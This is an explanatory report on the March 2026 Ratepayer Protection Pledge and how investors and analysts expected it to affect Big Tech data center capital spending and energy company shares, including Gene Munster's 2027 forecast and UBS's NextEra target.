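# Investor expectations of higher Big Tech capital spending after the March 2026 Ratepayer Protection Pledge

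## The pledge and the spending plans it met

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary agreement about who pays for the electricity that American data centers use. Seven technology companies signed it at the White House on 4 March 2026: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They promised to cover the full cost of the power plants and grid connections that their data centers need, so that none of it reaches household bills. (A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility's rates.)

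Four of the signatories, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, were already among the largest corporate investors in the world. Early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $640 billion that year, mostly on data centers for AI. Some investors expected the pledge to push spending even higher in 2027, because a company that has to supply its own power has one more expensive thing to build. Whether the pledge implies higher capital spending depends partly on what the companies promised and what accountants count as capital spending.

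### Rising bills and local opposition

When the companies signed the pledge, electricity prices had risen 6.3% in a year, as Boak and Daly (2026) noted in *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*. Communities across the country were fighting new data centers over bills, pollution and water use. Anger about power prices had helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey the previous autumn. President Trump acknowledged at the signing that some communities had turned data centers away, and said the industry needed "some PR help".

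A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills because of how utilities are regulated. In much of the country, a state commission sets rates that let the local utility recover what it spends on plants and power lines, plus a return. If the utility builds for one very large customer, it can spread the cost over all its customers. Hitchcock (2026), in *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech*, identifies this as the main way data centers raise household rates, and cites an estimate by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that transmission projects for data centers added $4.3 billion to customers' costs in seven states in 2024.

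But a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can bring everyone else's rates down. Hitchcock cites work the consultancy E3 did for Amazon, which reports a California utility's projection that data center growth could cut household bills there by up to 2%. Another consultancy, Charles River Associates, working for the utilities' trade group, found that average residential rates had roughly kept pace with inflation over five years, and that wildfire spending and volatile wholesale markets explained the worst increases in California and the Northeast.

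Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that even that study made an exception for PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and neighboring states. PJM runs auctions that pay generators to be available when the grid needs them. Forecasts of data center demand helped push the auction price up 833% between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 delivery years, and it rose another 22% the following year. Every customer in a PJM zone pays the same capacity price, so the market can't charge the extra cost to data centers alone. Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no plants and pass the price directly to customers, had the country's largest residential rate increases in the year to October 2025, at 18.4% and 17.5%. The grievance therefore seems justified, but only in some regions. Two of the three states where it influenced elections,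 Virginia and New Jersey, are in PJM.

In January 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of all 13 states in the PJM grid region signed a non-binding statement urging PJM to auction 15-year contracts for new power plants and to put data centers in a separate rate class that would pay more of the cost. The March pledge extended much the same idea nationwide.

### What the companies promised

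Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source* quotes him telling Congress that technology companies "can build their own power plants as part of their factory". The document the companies signed eight days later is looser than his description.

The pledge has five commitments, three of which could be expensive. First, the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* says companies will "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need and pay its full cost, "whether by building, or buying from, new or otherwise additive power plants". The text does not define "additive", which presumably covers output the grid would otherwise lack, such as that of a reopened nuclear reactor. Where possible, the companies will also add capacity beyond their own needs.

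In the second commitment, the companies agree to pay for all the new power delivery upgrades needed to serve them. A new data center often needs a substation and sometimes a long transmission line, and the utility may also have to strengthen equipment far from the site.

Under the third commitment, the companies will negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. Utilities have to build ahead of demand, and nobody knows how many of the proposed data centers will open. Regulators fear that if one opens late, at half the planned size, or never, other customers will have to cover the cost of the plant built for it unless there is some guarantee. A company that pays regardless of use takes on that risk itself, along with a fixed obligation that may run for many years instead of a bill that rises and falls with use.

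The last two commitments are cheaper. The companies will hire and train people locally, and will coordinate with grid operators and lend their backup generators "whenever possible" when power is scarce.

A company can meet the pledge without owning a power plant, for example by signing a long-term contract for the output of someone else's new plant. At the ceremony, Trump said the companies were "going to be making their own electricity" and would not be taking it from the grid. But in the same speech, recorded in the White House's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), he summarized the first commitment as a promise to "provide or pay for" the power, which is closer to the text. Some signatories do plan to generate their own power. xAI said it would develop 1.2 gigawatts, somewhat more than a large nuclear reactor produces, as the main supply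 for its supercomputer on the Tennessee–Mississippi border. However, investors who understand the pledge as "build your own power plant" will expect technology companies to spend much more on construction than the wording requires.

Trump also signed a proclamation that day. It was published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) and declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States". The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. In July, the administration extended it to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers.

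### Capital spending, forecasts and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years. For the companies in this report, that means "data centers, servers, and power infrastructure" (Fortune, 2026). Investors use three more terms when they discuss capex, and an invented company can illustrate them.

Suppose the company spent $10 billion on such assets last year. Four analysts forecast $11 billion, $12 billion, $12 billion and $13 billion for this year. Their average, $12 billion, is the consensus, and it implies growth of 20%. The company then publishes its own forecast, called guidance, of $14 billion to $16 billion. The midpoint implies growth of 50%. Suppose it does spend $15 billion, with $9 billion going to servers that it expects to use for six years and $6 billion to buildings that it expects to use for 30. All $15 billion is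 capex this year, but the company deducts the cost from profit over the years it expects to use the assets, at $1.5 billion a year for the servers and $0.2 billion a year for the buildings. This yearly charge of $1.7 billion is depreciation.

These proportions are realistic. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said on the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that about 60% of its 2025 technical investment went into servers and the rest into data centers and networking equipment. Alphabet generally depreciates servers over six years and data centers over seven to 40, according to remarks quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Its capex in 2025 was $91.4 billion, while its depreciation was $21.1 billion, up 38% in a year, so most of that spending will reduce profits in later years.

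By contrast, a company deducts its electricity bill from profit as it uses the power. Ashkenazi listed energy as an operating cost alongside depreciation. The pledge's effect on capex therefore depends on how a signatory meets it. A signatory that builds a gas plant adds the whole price to its capex, while one that agrees to a higher electricity rate may add nothing, though it might pay just as much over 20 years.

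Neither company guidance nor the analyst consensus is firm. Alphabet warned that supply, component prices and the timing of payments could all change its reported figure. Analysts' estimates had just proved far too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) reports that analysts expected Alphabet to spend $115 billion in 2026 on one data provider's average and $119.5 billion on another's. On 4 February the company guided to between $175 billion and $185 billion, with a midpoint more than 50% above either average. The next day Amazon announced about $200 billion, while analysts had expected $150 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026). Misses this large, a month before the pledge, are a reason for caution in using the consensus to estimate what these companies would have spent without the pledge.

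### Why published totals differ

Reputable sources give quite different figures for what the four companies spent in 2025, though they could both be correct. Platformonomics, a blog by Charles Fitzgerald that has tracked this spending for ten years, gives $416 billion in its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Axios gives $359 billion in *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), citing a Bloomberg tally.

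Much of the gap comes from finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company uses a server or building for most of its life and pays in installments, and accountants treat this much like a purchase on credit. Some capex totals include these assets, while others count only cash purchases. The cash-flow statement from Amazon (2026) supports three totals for 2025: $131.8 billion in purchases of property and equipment, $128.3 billion after subtracting proceeds from sales and incentives, and $134.7 billion if assets acquired under finance leases are added to the original purchases. Meta (2026) reports $72.2 billion, including $2.5 billion of finance lease repayments, which it counts because it believes leased equipment meets the same need as purchased equipment.

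The choice hardly matters for those two companies, but it does for Microsoft. In the last three months of 2025, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $37.5 billion, including $6.7 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. It paid $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment in the same period. By Platformonomics' count, leases came to about $29 billion over the whole year, about a quarter of Microsoft's spending.

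Microsoft's fiscal year also makes the totals harder to compare. It runs from July to June, so its fiscal 2025 ended halfway through the other companies' fiscal years. Because spending rose by more than half in a year, a 12-month period that starts six months earlier includes much less of it. Leases at the three companies that use them account for about $34 billion of the $57 billion difference between the two totals, and Amazon's sales and incentives could account for another $3.5 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year is the most likely source of most of the remainder.

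The choice of base greatly changes the growth rate. Axios's figure of $650 billion for 2026 is 81% above the $359 billion base, while Platformonomics' count of $640 billion is 54% above the $416 billion base. The planned totals are nearly the same, but the growth rates differ by 27 percentage points, which is more than many forecasters' entire growth estimate for a year.

### Where spending stood in early March 2026

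The table uses the wider definition, which includes finance leases. The 2025 figures come from the blog Platformonomics. The 2026 figures are the companies' own guidance, except for Microsoft's, which Platformonomics estimated. Its *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave no figure for the calendar year until April.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of early March |
|---|---|---|
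| Amazon | $134.7 billion | about $200 billion |
| Microsoft | $118.0 billion | more than $140 billion (estimate) |
| Alphabet | $91.5 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Total | $416.4 billion | more than $640 billion |

Other totals from those weeks were similar. Angelo (2026) reported more than $630 billion in Fortune, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited $650 billion at the signing. The companies later raised their spending plans.

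These totals only roughly match the spending the pledge covers. They are worldwide, while the pledge concerns data centers in the United States. Amazon's $134.7 billion includes warehouses and satellites, and its cloud business accounted for $96.5 billion of it. The table also leaves out spending by OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, which signed the pledge too.

All the companies issued their guidance between 28 January and 5 February, before Trump had announced anything to Congress, so $640 billion is a rough baseline for measuring how much spending the pledge added. Trump said at the ceremony that it had taken him six months to convince people he was serious about companies building their own plants, so the budgets may already have included some spending on those plants.

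The companies also had less spare cash than their size suggests. Amazon's operations generated $139.5 billion in 2025, well short of the $200 billion it planned to invest in 2026. Alphabet's generated $164.7 billion, less than the bottom of its planned range, and Meta's generated $115.8 billion, just above the bottom of its range. Of the four, only Microsoft, at $160.5 billion, generated clearly more than its spending in the table. Profits may grow, and all four can borrow. But any power plants they chose to own would compete with servers for money, and shareholders were already uneasy. Amazon's stock had its worst day in six months after the company announced its plan.

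## Gene Munster's forecast of 40% growth in 2027

On the day the companies signed the pledge, the investor Gene Munster predicted that capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would grow 40% in 2027. Analysts expected 14% on average. Munster attributed the difference, roughly $170 billion, partly to the pledge.

### Munster and his firm

Munster is a co-founder and managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm in Minneapolis. He previously spent 21 years at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, where he covered Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook as an analyst, according to Deepwater's *Who We Are*. He used to write the kind of forecasts that make up the consensus, and he knows three of the four companies discussed in this report well.

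Deepwater Asset Management is a small firm. According to its *Our Approach*, it manages or advises on just over $625 million in young private companies and listed technology shares. In *Gene Munster-Led Firm Announces a Range of New Funds*, it announced a "long-only" growth fund, which buys shares and doesn't bet against them. Fintool, a financial data site, counts 19 shareholdings worth $253 million in Deepwater's regulatory filing for June 2025. The firm had recently bought more shares of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, and Broadcom, which designs AI chips. Both companies sell more when the big technology companies spend more. Deepwater may have changed its holdings by March 2026, but a firm with this strategy gains if other investors believe the boom will last.

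It is less clear that Munster's forecast would help the four companies' own shares. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) compares five suppliers that depend heavily on AI spending, including Vertiv, with five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. Between January and late August 2026, the suppliers' shares returned 100% on average, while the hyperscalers' lost 3.6%. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plan in July. Someone who only wanted to talk up Alphabet would probably not have predicted even higher spending.

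### What Munster predicted

Munster (2026) made the forecast in a post of a few lines, writing that Big Tech capex in 2027 would be "meaningfully higher" than analysts expected, "in part because of" the pledge. He also wrote that technology companies are "happy to pay for power", that the AI arms race is shifting "from silicon to power", and that the cost will mean "higher capex for longer".

Munster expected the companies' capex to grow about 65% in 2026, after 70% in 2025. For 2027, he forecast 40% growth and put the consensus at 14%. He listed the consensus for each company as 13% for Google, 6% for Amazon, 13% for Meta and 19% for Microsoft. He gave no forecasts of his own for individual companies, and he didn't say how much of the difference between his 2027 forecast and the consensus was due to power rather than other causes.

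The four company figures don't quite produce 14%. The table applies them to the companies' 2026 plans as of early March, using the midpoint of any range a company gave and Platformonomics' minimum estimate for Microsoft.

| Company | Plan for 2026 | Consensus growth in 2027 | Implied spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | 6% | $212 billion |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | 13% | $203 billion |
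| Microsoft | $140 billion | 19% | $167 billion |
| Meta | $125 billion | 13% | $141 billion |
| Total | $645 billion | 12% | $723 billion |

Munster may have taken his 14% from a wider group of companies or from a different date. The discrepancy is about $12 billion, which is small compared with the gap between his forecast and the consensus. Correcting it would widen that gap slightly.

### The forecast in dollars

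Bloomberg expected the four companies to spend about $650 billion in 2026, a figure that Tech Jack Solutions' *The $650 Billion Capex Wave* also uses. Growth of 14% would raise that to about $740 billion in 2027, and growth of 40% would raise it to $910 billion. The $170 billion difference is more than Meta planned to spend in all of 2026.

The choice of base matters much less here than it did for the 2026 growth rates. Cingari (2026) reports in *AI Overdrive* that Goldman Sachs put the consensus for 2026 at $667 billion a week before Munster's post. On that base, the gap is $173 billion.

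Munster's 40% forecast looks less bold in dollars, because it amounts to predicting that spending would rise by about as much in 2027 as in 2026. If spending grew 65% to reach $650 billion in 2026, it must have been about $394 billion in 2025, a rise of roughly $256 billion. Growth of 40% in 2027 would add $260 billion. Analysts were predicting an increase of $91 billion, little more than a third as much. An investor could expect 40% growth without a new cause such as the pledge, simply by assuming that the annual increase would hold steady.

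Analysts had reasons to expect a slowdown. Goldman Sachs calculated that capex at the 2026 consensus would use about 92% of the companies' operating cash flow, which implies a cash flow of some $725 billion. Munster's $910 billion would be a quarter more than that, so the companies would have to earn much more in 2027 or borrow heavily. Goldman also expected growth to start slowing in the second half of 2026. But in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), its analysts judged that supply bottlenecks or investors' patience were more likely to limit spending than cash or balance sheets.

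### From the pledge to higher spending

Munster's post leaves much of the argument unstated. For the pledge to explain part of the $170 billion, five things have to be true:

1. The companies must fund new power for their data centers.
2. They are willing to do so.
3. The cost enters their capex.
4. The cost is large enough to move a total of $650 billion.
5. Analysts have not already counted it.

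Munster asserted that the companies are willing and that the cost becomes capex. He left the rest to the reader.

Contracts are the best evidence on whether the companies must fund power. If the pledge constrains the signatories even though nothing enforces it, then in deals made after March 2026 they should pay for more new generation and grid equipment than before, and accept minimum payments they would once have refused. The constraint would be even clearer if a company broke the pledge and faced consequences for it, such as losing a permit.

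The companies' willingness to pay for power is easier to believe, since they can use the power as long as they keep building. One test could be whether they keep building in states that charge large customers more. But a company that is happy to pay for power was probably paying for it before 4 March, in which case the pledge adds little. Munster's conclusion depends on the companies being willing to spend money that they weren't already planning to spend.

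The cost counts toward capex if a company builds its own power plants rather than paying others for power. Company accounts can show which it is doing, at least where they list power plants separately from other construction.

New power plants would cost too little to account for most of the $170 billion gap. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* expects AI chips to need nearly 20 gigawatts of additional data center capacity by 2027. Goldman Sachs assumes that new power costs $2,500 per kilowatt. At that price, even if the companies bought and owned plants for all 20 gigawatts and paid for them within the year, they would spend about $50 billion, less than a third of the gap. This is consistent with Munster's claim, which he qualified with "in part".

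The evidence mostly goes against a shift in spending "from silicon to power". Creative Strategies estimates that hyperscalers used to divide their capex about equally between equipment and facilities, and that roughly 66% now goes to equipment. Munster also forecast that revenue at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would grow 40% in calendar 2027, against a consensus of 28%, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Joins Hyperscaler AI Boom as Nvidia Seen Hitting 40% Growth*. This is separate from his forecast of 40% growth in capex. If both came true, spending on Nvidia's chips would keep pace with total capex, which leaves little room for a shift away from silicon, though some is possible because Nvidia has many other customers. Munster may have meant only that power had become the scarce input, not that it would take a larger share of spending.

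The forecast is for 2027, but power plants take years to plan and build. A company that ordered one because of the pledge might pay a deposit in 2027 and most of the price later. That pattern fits "higher capex for longer" better than it fits a jump in the first full year after the pledge.

The dates of analysts' revisions should help show whether they had already counted the cost of the pledge. If the pledge was news to them, they should have raised their 2027 estimates within days of Trump's speech to Congress or of the signing, and mentioned power when they did. If they waited for the companies' next quarterly results, they were probably responding to new budgets. A published model with a separate line for power plants would be better evidence than the dates, because it would show what an analyst had included before the pledge and added after it.

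The pledge could also raise capex in a way Munster didn't mention. Local opposition was blocking some data centers, and Goldman thought supply bottlenecks were more likely than a lack of cash to limit spending. If the promise to protect household bills persuades more communities to accept data centers, the companies can build more of them, and most of the additional money will go on chips. Capex could then grow by the 40% Munster forecast, partly because of the pledge, even if the companies spend little on power plants. Evidence for this would include planning approvals in places that had previously refused data centers, as well as power contracts.

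### Analysts' record of low forecasts

A simpler explanation for the $170 billion gap is that analysts had been underestimating this spending for years. Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the year. Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

*AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) shows in dollars how far estimates missed for the same four companies Munster covered. Kindig's investment firm owned shares in Nvidia and the memory-chip maker Micron when she wrote, so she had a financial interest in concluding that estimates were still too low. However, her figures for 2025 and 2026 draw on Goldman's data and agree with the bank's own account.

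| Year | When analysts made the forecast | Forecast | Actual spending | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Early forecasts | about $200 billion | just over $250 billion | 25% |
| 2025 | September 2024 | $253 billion | $410 billion | 62% |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | $280 billion | $410 billion | 46% |
| 2025 | Mid-2025 | $308–325 billion | $410 billion | 26–33% |

The 46% is a fairer measure of a year-ahead forecast than the 62% Kindig emphasizes, and it is still a very large error. Halfway through 2025, with some of the year's spending already reported, analysts were still too low by at least $85 billion. Kindig says analysts first expected 30% growth for 2024, while Goldman says 20%, probably because the two counts cover different companies or start from different dates.

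Forecasts were also too low in early 2026, before anyone signed the pledge. In late January, Fortune reported that Goldman expected AI capex of $539 billion in 2026 and $629 billion in 2027. Within about a week, the four companies' plans for 2026 exceeded $640 billion, more than Goldman had forecast for 2027. Also in January, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put the 2026 consensus at almost $500 billion for a group that also included Apple. By Goldman's count, analysts raised their 2026 estimates by $127 billion during that earnings season.

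Analysts seem to follow the companies' guidance more than they anticipate it. In *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, Barton describes them as raising their projections with each new company update. By his account, the consensus for 2026 had reached about $518 billion after one round of results, 65% above what analysts had expected at the beginning of the year. In early March 2026, the companies' formal spending ranges covered only 2026, and the cautious 14% estimate for 2027 may reflect little more than the lack of formal guidance for that year.

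Analysts' past underestimates are large enough to account for the whole gap between Munster's forecast and the consensus. His $910 billion is 23% above the consensus figure of about $740 billion. If analysts repeated their error for 2024, the smaller of the two annual misses, spending in 2027 would reach about $925 billion even if the pledge had no effect. An error as large as the one they made at the start of 2025 would take it to nearly $1.1 trillion.

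Munster's earlier forecasts also suggest that the pledge was a small part of his reasoning. Verma reports in *AI Surge* that Munster predicted 50% capex growth for 2026, far above the consensus. By March he had raised his forecast to about 65%. On 10 February, three weeks before the signing, he told CNBC that investors should prepare for five to ten years of elevated capital spending. Gairola (2026) reports in *Gene Munster Reckons AI Is In its 2nd Innings Not 3rd* that his reason was demand for inference, the computing that a trained AI model does each time somebody uses it. Munster therefore already expected "higher capex for longer" before the pledge, which gave him another argument for it.

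Comparing Munster's forecasts with the consensus gives a rough idea of how much that argument added to his 2027 figure. Barton puts consensus growth for 2026 at 29%, about 21 percentage points below Munster's 50%. For 2027 the gap was 26 points. If the pledge accounted for all five extra points, they would represent about $33 billion. That, unlike $170 billion, is a plausible amount to spend on power, but Munster made no such calculation, and the gap could have widened for other reasons.

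Other forecasters predicted similar growth using different methods. In June 2026 the Goldman analyst Ryan Hammond forecast growth of 45% in 2027, to about $1.1 trillion. The Chinese-language report *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026) explains that Hammond assumed additional investment in AI infrastructure would reach 2–3% of GDP, as investment did when countries built railways and the car industry. That analogy may be wrong, but a forecaster could use it to predict growth above 40% without a theory about who pays for electricity.

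Analysts have a short history of forecasting too low, and it may not continue. They could overcorrect, or the companies could run into the limits on cash that Goldman described. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that some analysts were trimming their forecasts by November 2026. The record also doesn't rule out an effect from the pledge, since the cost of power could be one of the things that analysts habitually leave out. But because forecasts have been too low before, total spending in 2027 can't show whether Munster was right about the cause. Growth of 40% would fit his explanation and another ordinary forecasting miss equally well. Telling them apart would require knowing how much of the increase was spent on power.

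By August 2026, the consensus estimate for 2027 had risen to $934.5 billion, according to Kindig, more than Munster's 40% forecast had implied in March. But the companies had also raised their plans for 2026, so this was growth of only 28%. Munster remained optimistic. Lange (2026) reports in *Gene Munster Says AI Stock Owners "Will Be More Than Rewarded"* that on 27 November, after Nvidia's shares had lost 30% in a month, he told CNBC that "the fundamentals continue to be better than expected". He was talking about whether to hold AI shares, and declined to say that prices had reached their lowest point.

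## UBS and other analysts on which energy companies would gain

Munster was writing about companies that buy power, while analysts who cover the energy industry forecast which companies would earn money from supplying it. On 5 March, the day after the signing, the Swiss bank UBS raised its price target for NextEra Energy, one of the largest American power companies, because of demand from data centers. UBS's reasons predated the pledge. Energy shares had reacted far more clearly in January to the plan for a special PJM power auction, and owners of existing power plants lost money that day.

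### How each kind of seller could profit

The pledge lets companies "build, bring, or buy" their power, so regulated utilities, independent power producers and equipment makers could all profit from the spending in different ways.

A regulated utility profits mainly by building. Its state commission adds the cost of a new plant or power line to the rate base, the total investment on which the utility is allowed to earn a return. For example, if a utility builds a $1 billion gas plant, raises half the money from shareholders, and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, the plant adds $50 million to profit in its first year and a little less each year as it depreciates. If a technology company covers the cost through a separate rate, the utility still earns its $50 million and households have less reason to object. The pledge could help utilities by making commissions more willing to approve construction.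 But if the technology company builds the plant itself, the utility earns a return only on any new power lines it builds.

An independent power producer sells at market or contract prices, with no guaranteed return, so it does best when power is scarce. In February, Constellation Energy and Vistra, two of the largest such producers, proposed a price cap of about $420 per megawatt per day for PJM's capacity auctions. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt plant would earn about $153 million a year just for being available. Each $100 reduction in the price would reduce that income by $36.5 million a year, with almost no offsetting savings. Because data centers raise the price and new power plants lower it, a policy that encourages both helps owners of existing plants only if the data centers arrive faster than the new plants.

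The pledge also creates a difficulty for these owners because it calls for "new or otherwise additive" power, and the ordinary output of an existing nuclear plant doesn't seem to qualify.

The case for equipment makers is the simplest. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, gets an order whether the buyer is a utility, an independent power producer or a technology company. Makers of gas engines and fuel cells benefit when data centers generate power on site. However, turbine makers had already sold most of their output for several years ahead, so extra demand may raise their prices before it increases deliveries.

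### UBS's note on NextEra

NextEra owns a regulated utility, Florida Power & Light, and a competitive business, NextEra Energy Resources, which builds power plants and sells their output across North America. According to Insider Monkey's *NextEra Energy (NEE) PT Raised to $104 at UBS*, UBS raised its price target 14%, from $91 to $104, and kept its "Buy" rating. The bank thought the competitive business had an advantage in supplying data centers because of its size and the range of plants it could build. UBS expected further contracts for new generation to reassure investors and lift the shares.

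UBS also reported that some investors doubted NextEra could meet its target of increasing earnings per share by at least 8% a year through 2035. They worried that its gas plant contracts and its data center projects in Florida might go badly. The company's figures give some support to their doubts. NextEra earned $3.71 a share in 2025, on its preferred measure, and forecast $3.92 to $4.02 for 2026. That is growth of 5.7% to 8.4%, so only the top of the range meets the target.

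UBS's new target is about 26 times the midpoint of that forecast. The median utility traded at less than 19 times earnings in April, according to the research firm Morningstar. A buyer at $104 would be paying for many years of unusually fast growth.

Insider Monkey's summary doesn't mention the pledge. *UBS Raises NextEra Energy (NEE) Target on Strength in NEER Segment* (Gill, 2026) gives the same reasons for the increase, strong demand for new generation and NextEra's ability to serve very large customers. Both accounts come from sites that recommend stocks, and a short summary could leave something out. But the reasons they report would have held without the pledge.

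Other analysts were making similar arguments that week, some before the signing. Good (2026), writing for S&P Global on 9 March, collected their comments on utilities' results for the last quarter of 2025. Barclays wrote on 2 March that utilities were now increasing earnings per share by close to 8% a year. On 3 March KeyBanc noted that smaller utilities without much new demand, such as Avista and Portland General Electric, were trading at the lower end of the group. Evercore made much the same distinction on 5 March. Several large utilities had just raised their investment plans, and analysts were revising their views to match. UBS's higher target for NextEra fits these revisions, and UBS would probably have raised it even without the pledge.

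UBS had also been optimistic about equipment makers for some time. Particle.news' *GE Vernova Draws Fresh Upgrades on AI Power Thesis After Share Pullback* reports that the bank raised its price target for GE Vernova to $835 after a December analyst meeting because it thought the company's long-term guidance was too cautious. Jefferies and Wells Fargo set targets of $815 and $831.

### How much power analysts expected data centers to need

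These price targets depend on forecasts of demand. In November 2025, UBS's *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution in power* (2025) put worldwide AI capex at $423 billion in 2025 and $1.3 trillion by 2030, which is growth of 25% a year. Steady growth at that rate implies about $529 billion in 2026 and $661 billion in 2027. By early February 2026, the four companies alone planned to spend more than $640 billion that year. The comparison is rough because their total includes some spending unrelated to AI, but UBS and other forecasters seem to have underestimated the boom.

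The same month, the UBS analyst Ken Liu compared planned AI data centers in the United States and China. Yicai Global's *UBS Lifts China Power Demand Growth Forecast to 8%* gives his figures for the next three years as 40 to 45 gigawatts in the United States and 5 to 6 in China. Liu thought the difference made it "too early to talk about a bubble". The comparison may be reassuring about China, but it can't show whether the American figure is a bubble.

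Goldman Sachs expected faster growth than Liu did. It forecast that American data centers would need 41 gigawatts in 2026 and 66 in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. That is an average increase of more than 17 gigawatts a year, compared with about 14 in Liu's figures.

Forecasts for 2030 differ more. Wilden (2026), in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, reports Bank of America's projection of a gap of over 100 gigawatts through 2030 between data center demand and the capacity utilities planned to add. Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* gives a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of up to 110 gigawatts of total data center capacity by then, an increase of about 80 from Goldman's 31 gigawatts. That increase would be too small to create Bank of America's gap even if utilities added nothing, so unless the two firms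 count capacity very differently, Bank of America was assuming much more data center growth.

The difference matters most to independent producers, because they profit when power is scarce. Equipment makers would do well under either forecast. Wood Mackenzie thought spending on power-generation equipment for American data centers could reach $65 billion by 2030, up from $2.6 billion in 2025.

Bank of America expected data centers to fill much of the gap with their own gas generation and batteries, which would take business away from utilities. The chief executive of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, another large turbine maker, disagreed in November, saying the cost of operating off the grid would push data centers back to utilities, according to Utility Dive's *FERC approves MISO plan to clear queue* (2026). His company can sell turbines to either, so he had no obvious reason to favor the utilities.

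### Share prices after the January auction plan

The reaction on 16 January shows that the same policy can affect these businesses very differently. That day the administration and the 13 governors published their plan for the PJM auction, in which technology companies would be the bidders. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) put the new construction at more than $15 billion.

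Investors at first treated the plan as good news for existing producers. Before the market opened, Vistra's shares were up nearly 3% and Constellation's and Talen Energy's nearly 2%, according to Stocktwits' *VST, CEG, TLN Stocks Rise Pre-Market On Trump-Backed Push*. By late morning all three had fallen sharply. The table shows the changes Kilgore reported in *These stocks have the most to lose from Trump's push*, along with Jefferies analysts' view of each company.

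| Company | Main business | Jefferies' view | Share price by late morning, 16 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Turbines and grid equipment | "Clearest winner" | +7.7% |
| Quanta Services | Building power lines and other infrastructure | Winner | +6.7% |
| Vistra | Independent power producer | Among the most at risk | −5.9% |
| Talen Energy | Independent power producer | Among the most at risk | −6.5% |
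| Constellation Energy | Independent power producer, mostly nuclear | Among the most at risk | −9.2% |

Investors feared that new plants would compete with the producers' own. Jefferies also thought that government intervention could endanger existing contracts, such as Constellation's 20-year deal with Microsoft. The shares were already expensive. Constellation's had risen 91% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, largely because investors expected power to stay scarce, so even a non-binding plan to increase supply could hurt the share price badly.

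A month later, Constellation, Vistra, AlphaGen and Earthrise offered PJM their own version of the auction. Their *Joint Stakeholder Proposal for Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) would hold it in September, with safeguards against overbuilding if demand is lower than expected and against speculative projects that never open. Both safeguards could benefit customers, who might otherwise pay for unneeded plants. But the companies own plants that would lose value in an oversupplied market.

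If investors had read the March pledge the same way as the January plan, equipment makers should have risen again and independent producers fallen.

### What shares did on 4 and 5 March

Sector returns on 4 March showed no such clear pattern. The S&P 500 rose 0.8%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Consumer discretionary and technology shares led, while energy, consumer staples and materials fell. The other six sectors, including utilities and industrials, rose by 0.6% or less. Constellation and Vistra are in the utilities sector, and GE Vernova and Quanta are in industrials, so on average shares in both sectors rose less than the market.

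The next day's *Stock Market Update* (2026) lists only energy, technology and consumer discretionary as rising sectors, so utilities fell, though by less than 2%. Industrials lost 2.2%, partly because higher fuel prices hurt airlines and the delivery company UPS. A single company could still have moved sharply, but there was no broad surge in buying of power companies or their equipment suppliers.

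The war in Iran would have made a small reaction hard to detect anyway. The United States and Israel had attacked over the weekend, and oil prices were driving markets around the world. South Korea's main index fell 12.1% on 4 March, its worst loss ever, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 3/4/2026* (2026). American shares rose that day because oil had stopped climbing and economic reports were good. On 5 March, with tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped, oil jumped 8.4% to about $81 a barrel and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 785 points. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.08% to 4.15%. Higher yields usually hurt utility shares, which many investors hold for their dividends.

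Amazon, which had just signed the pledge, gained 3.9% on 4 March and another 1% the next day. Its shareholders evidently either didn't see the pledge as an expensive new obligation or were more interested in other news. Many other large growth companies also rose, so Amazon's gain isn't evidence that investors liked the pledge.

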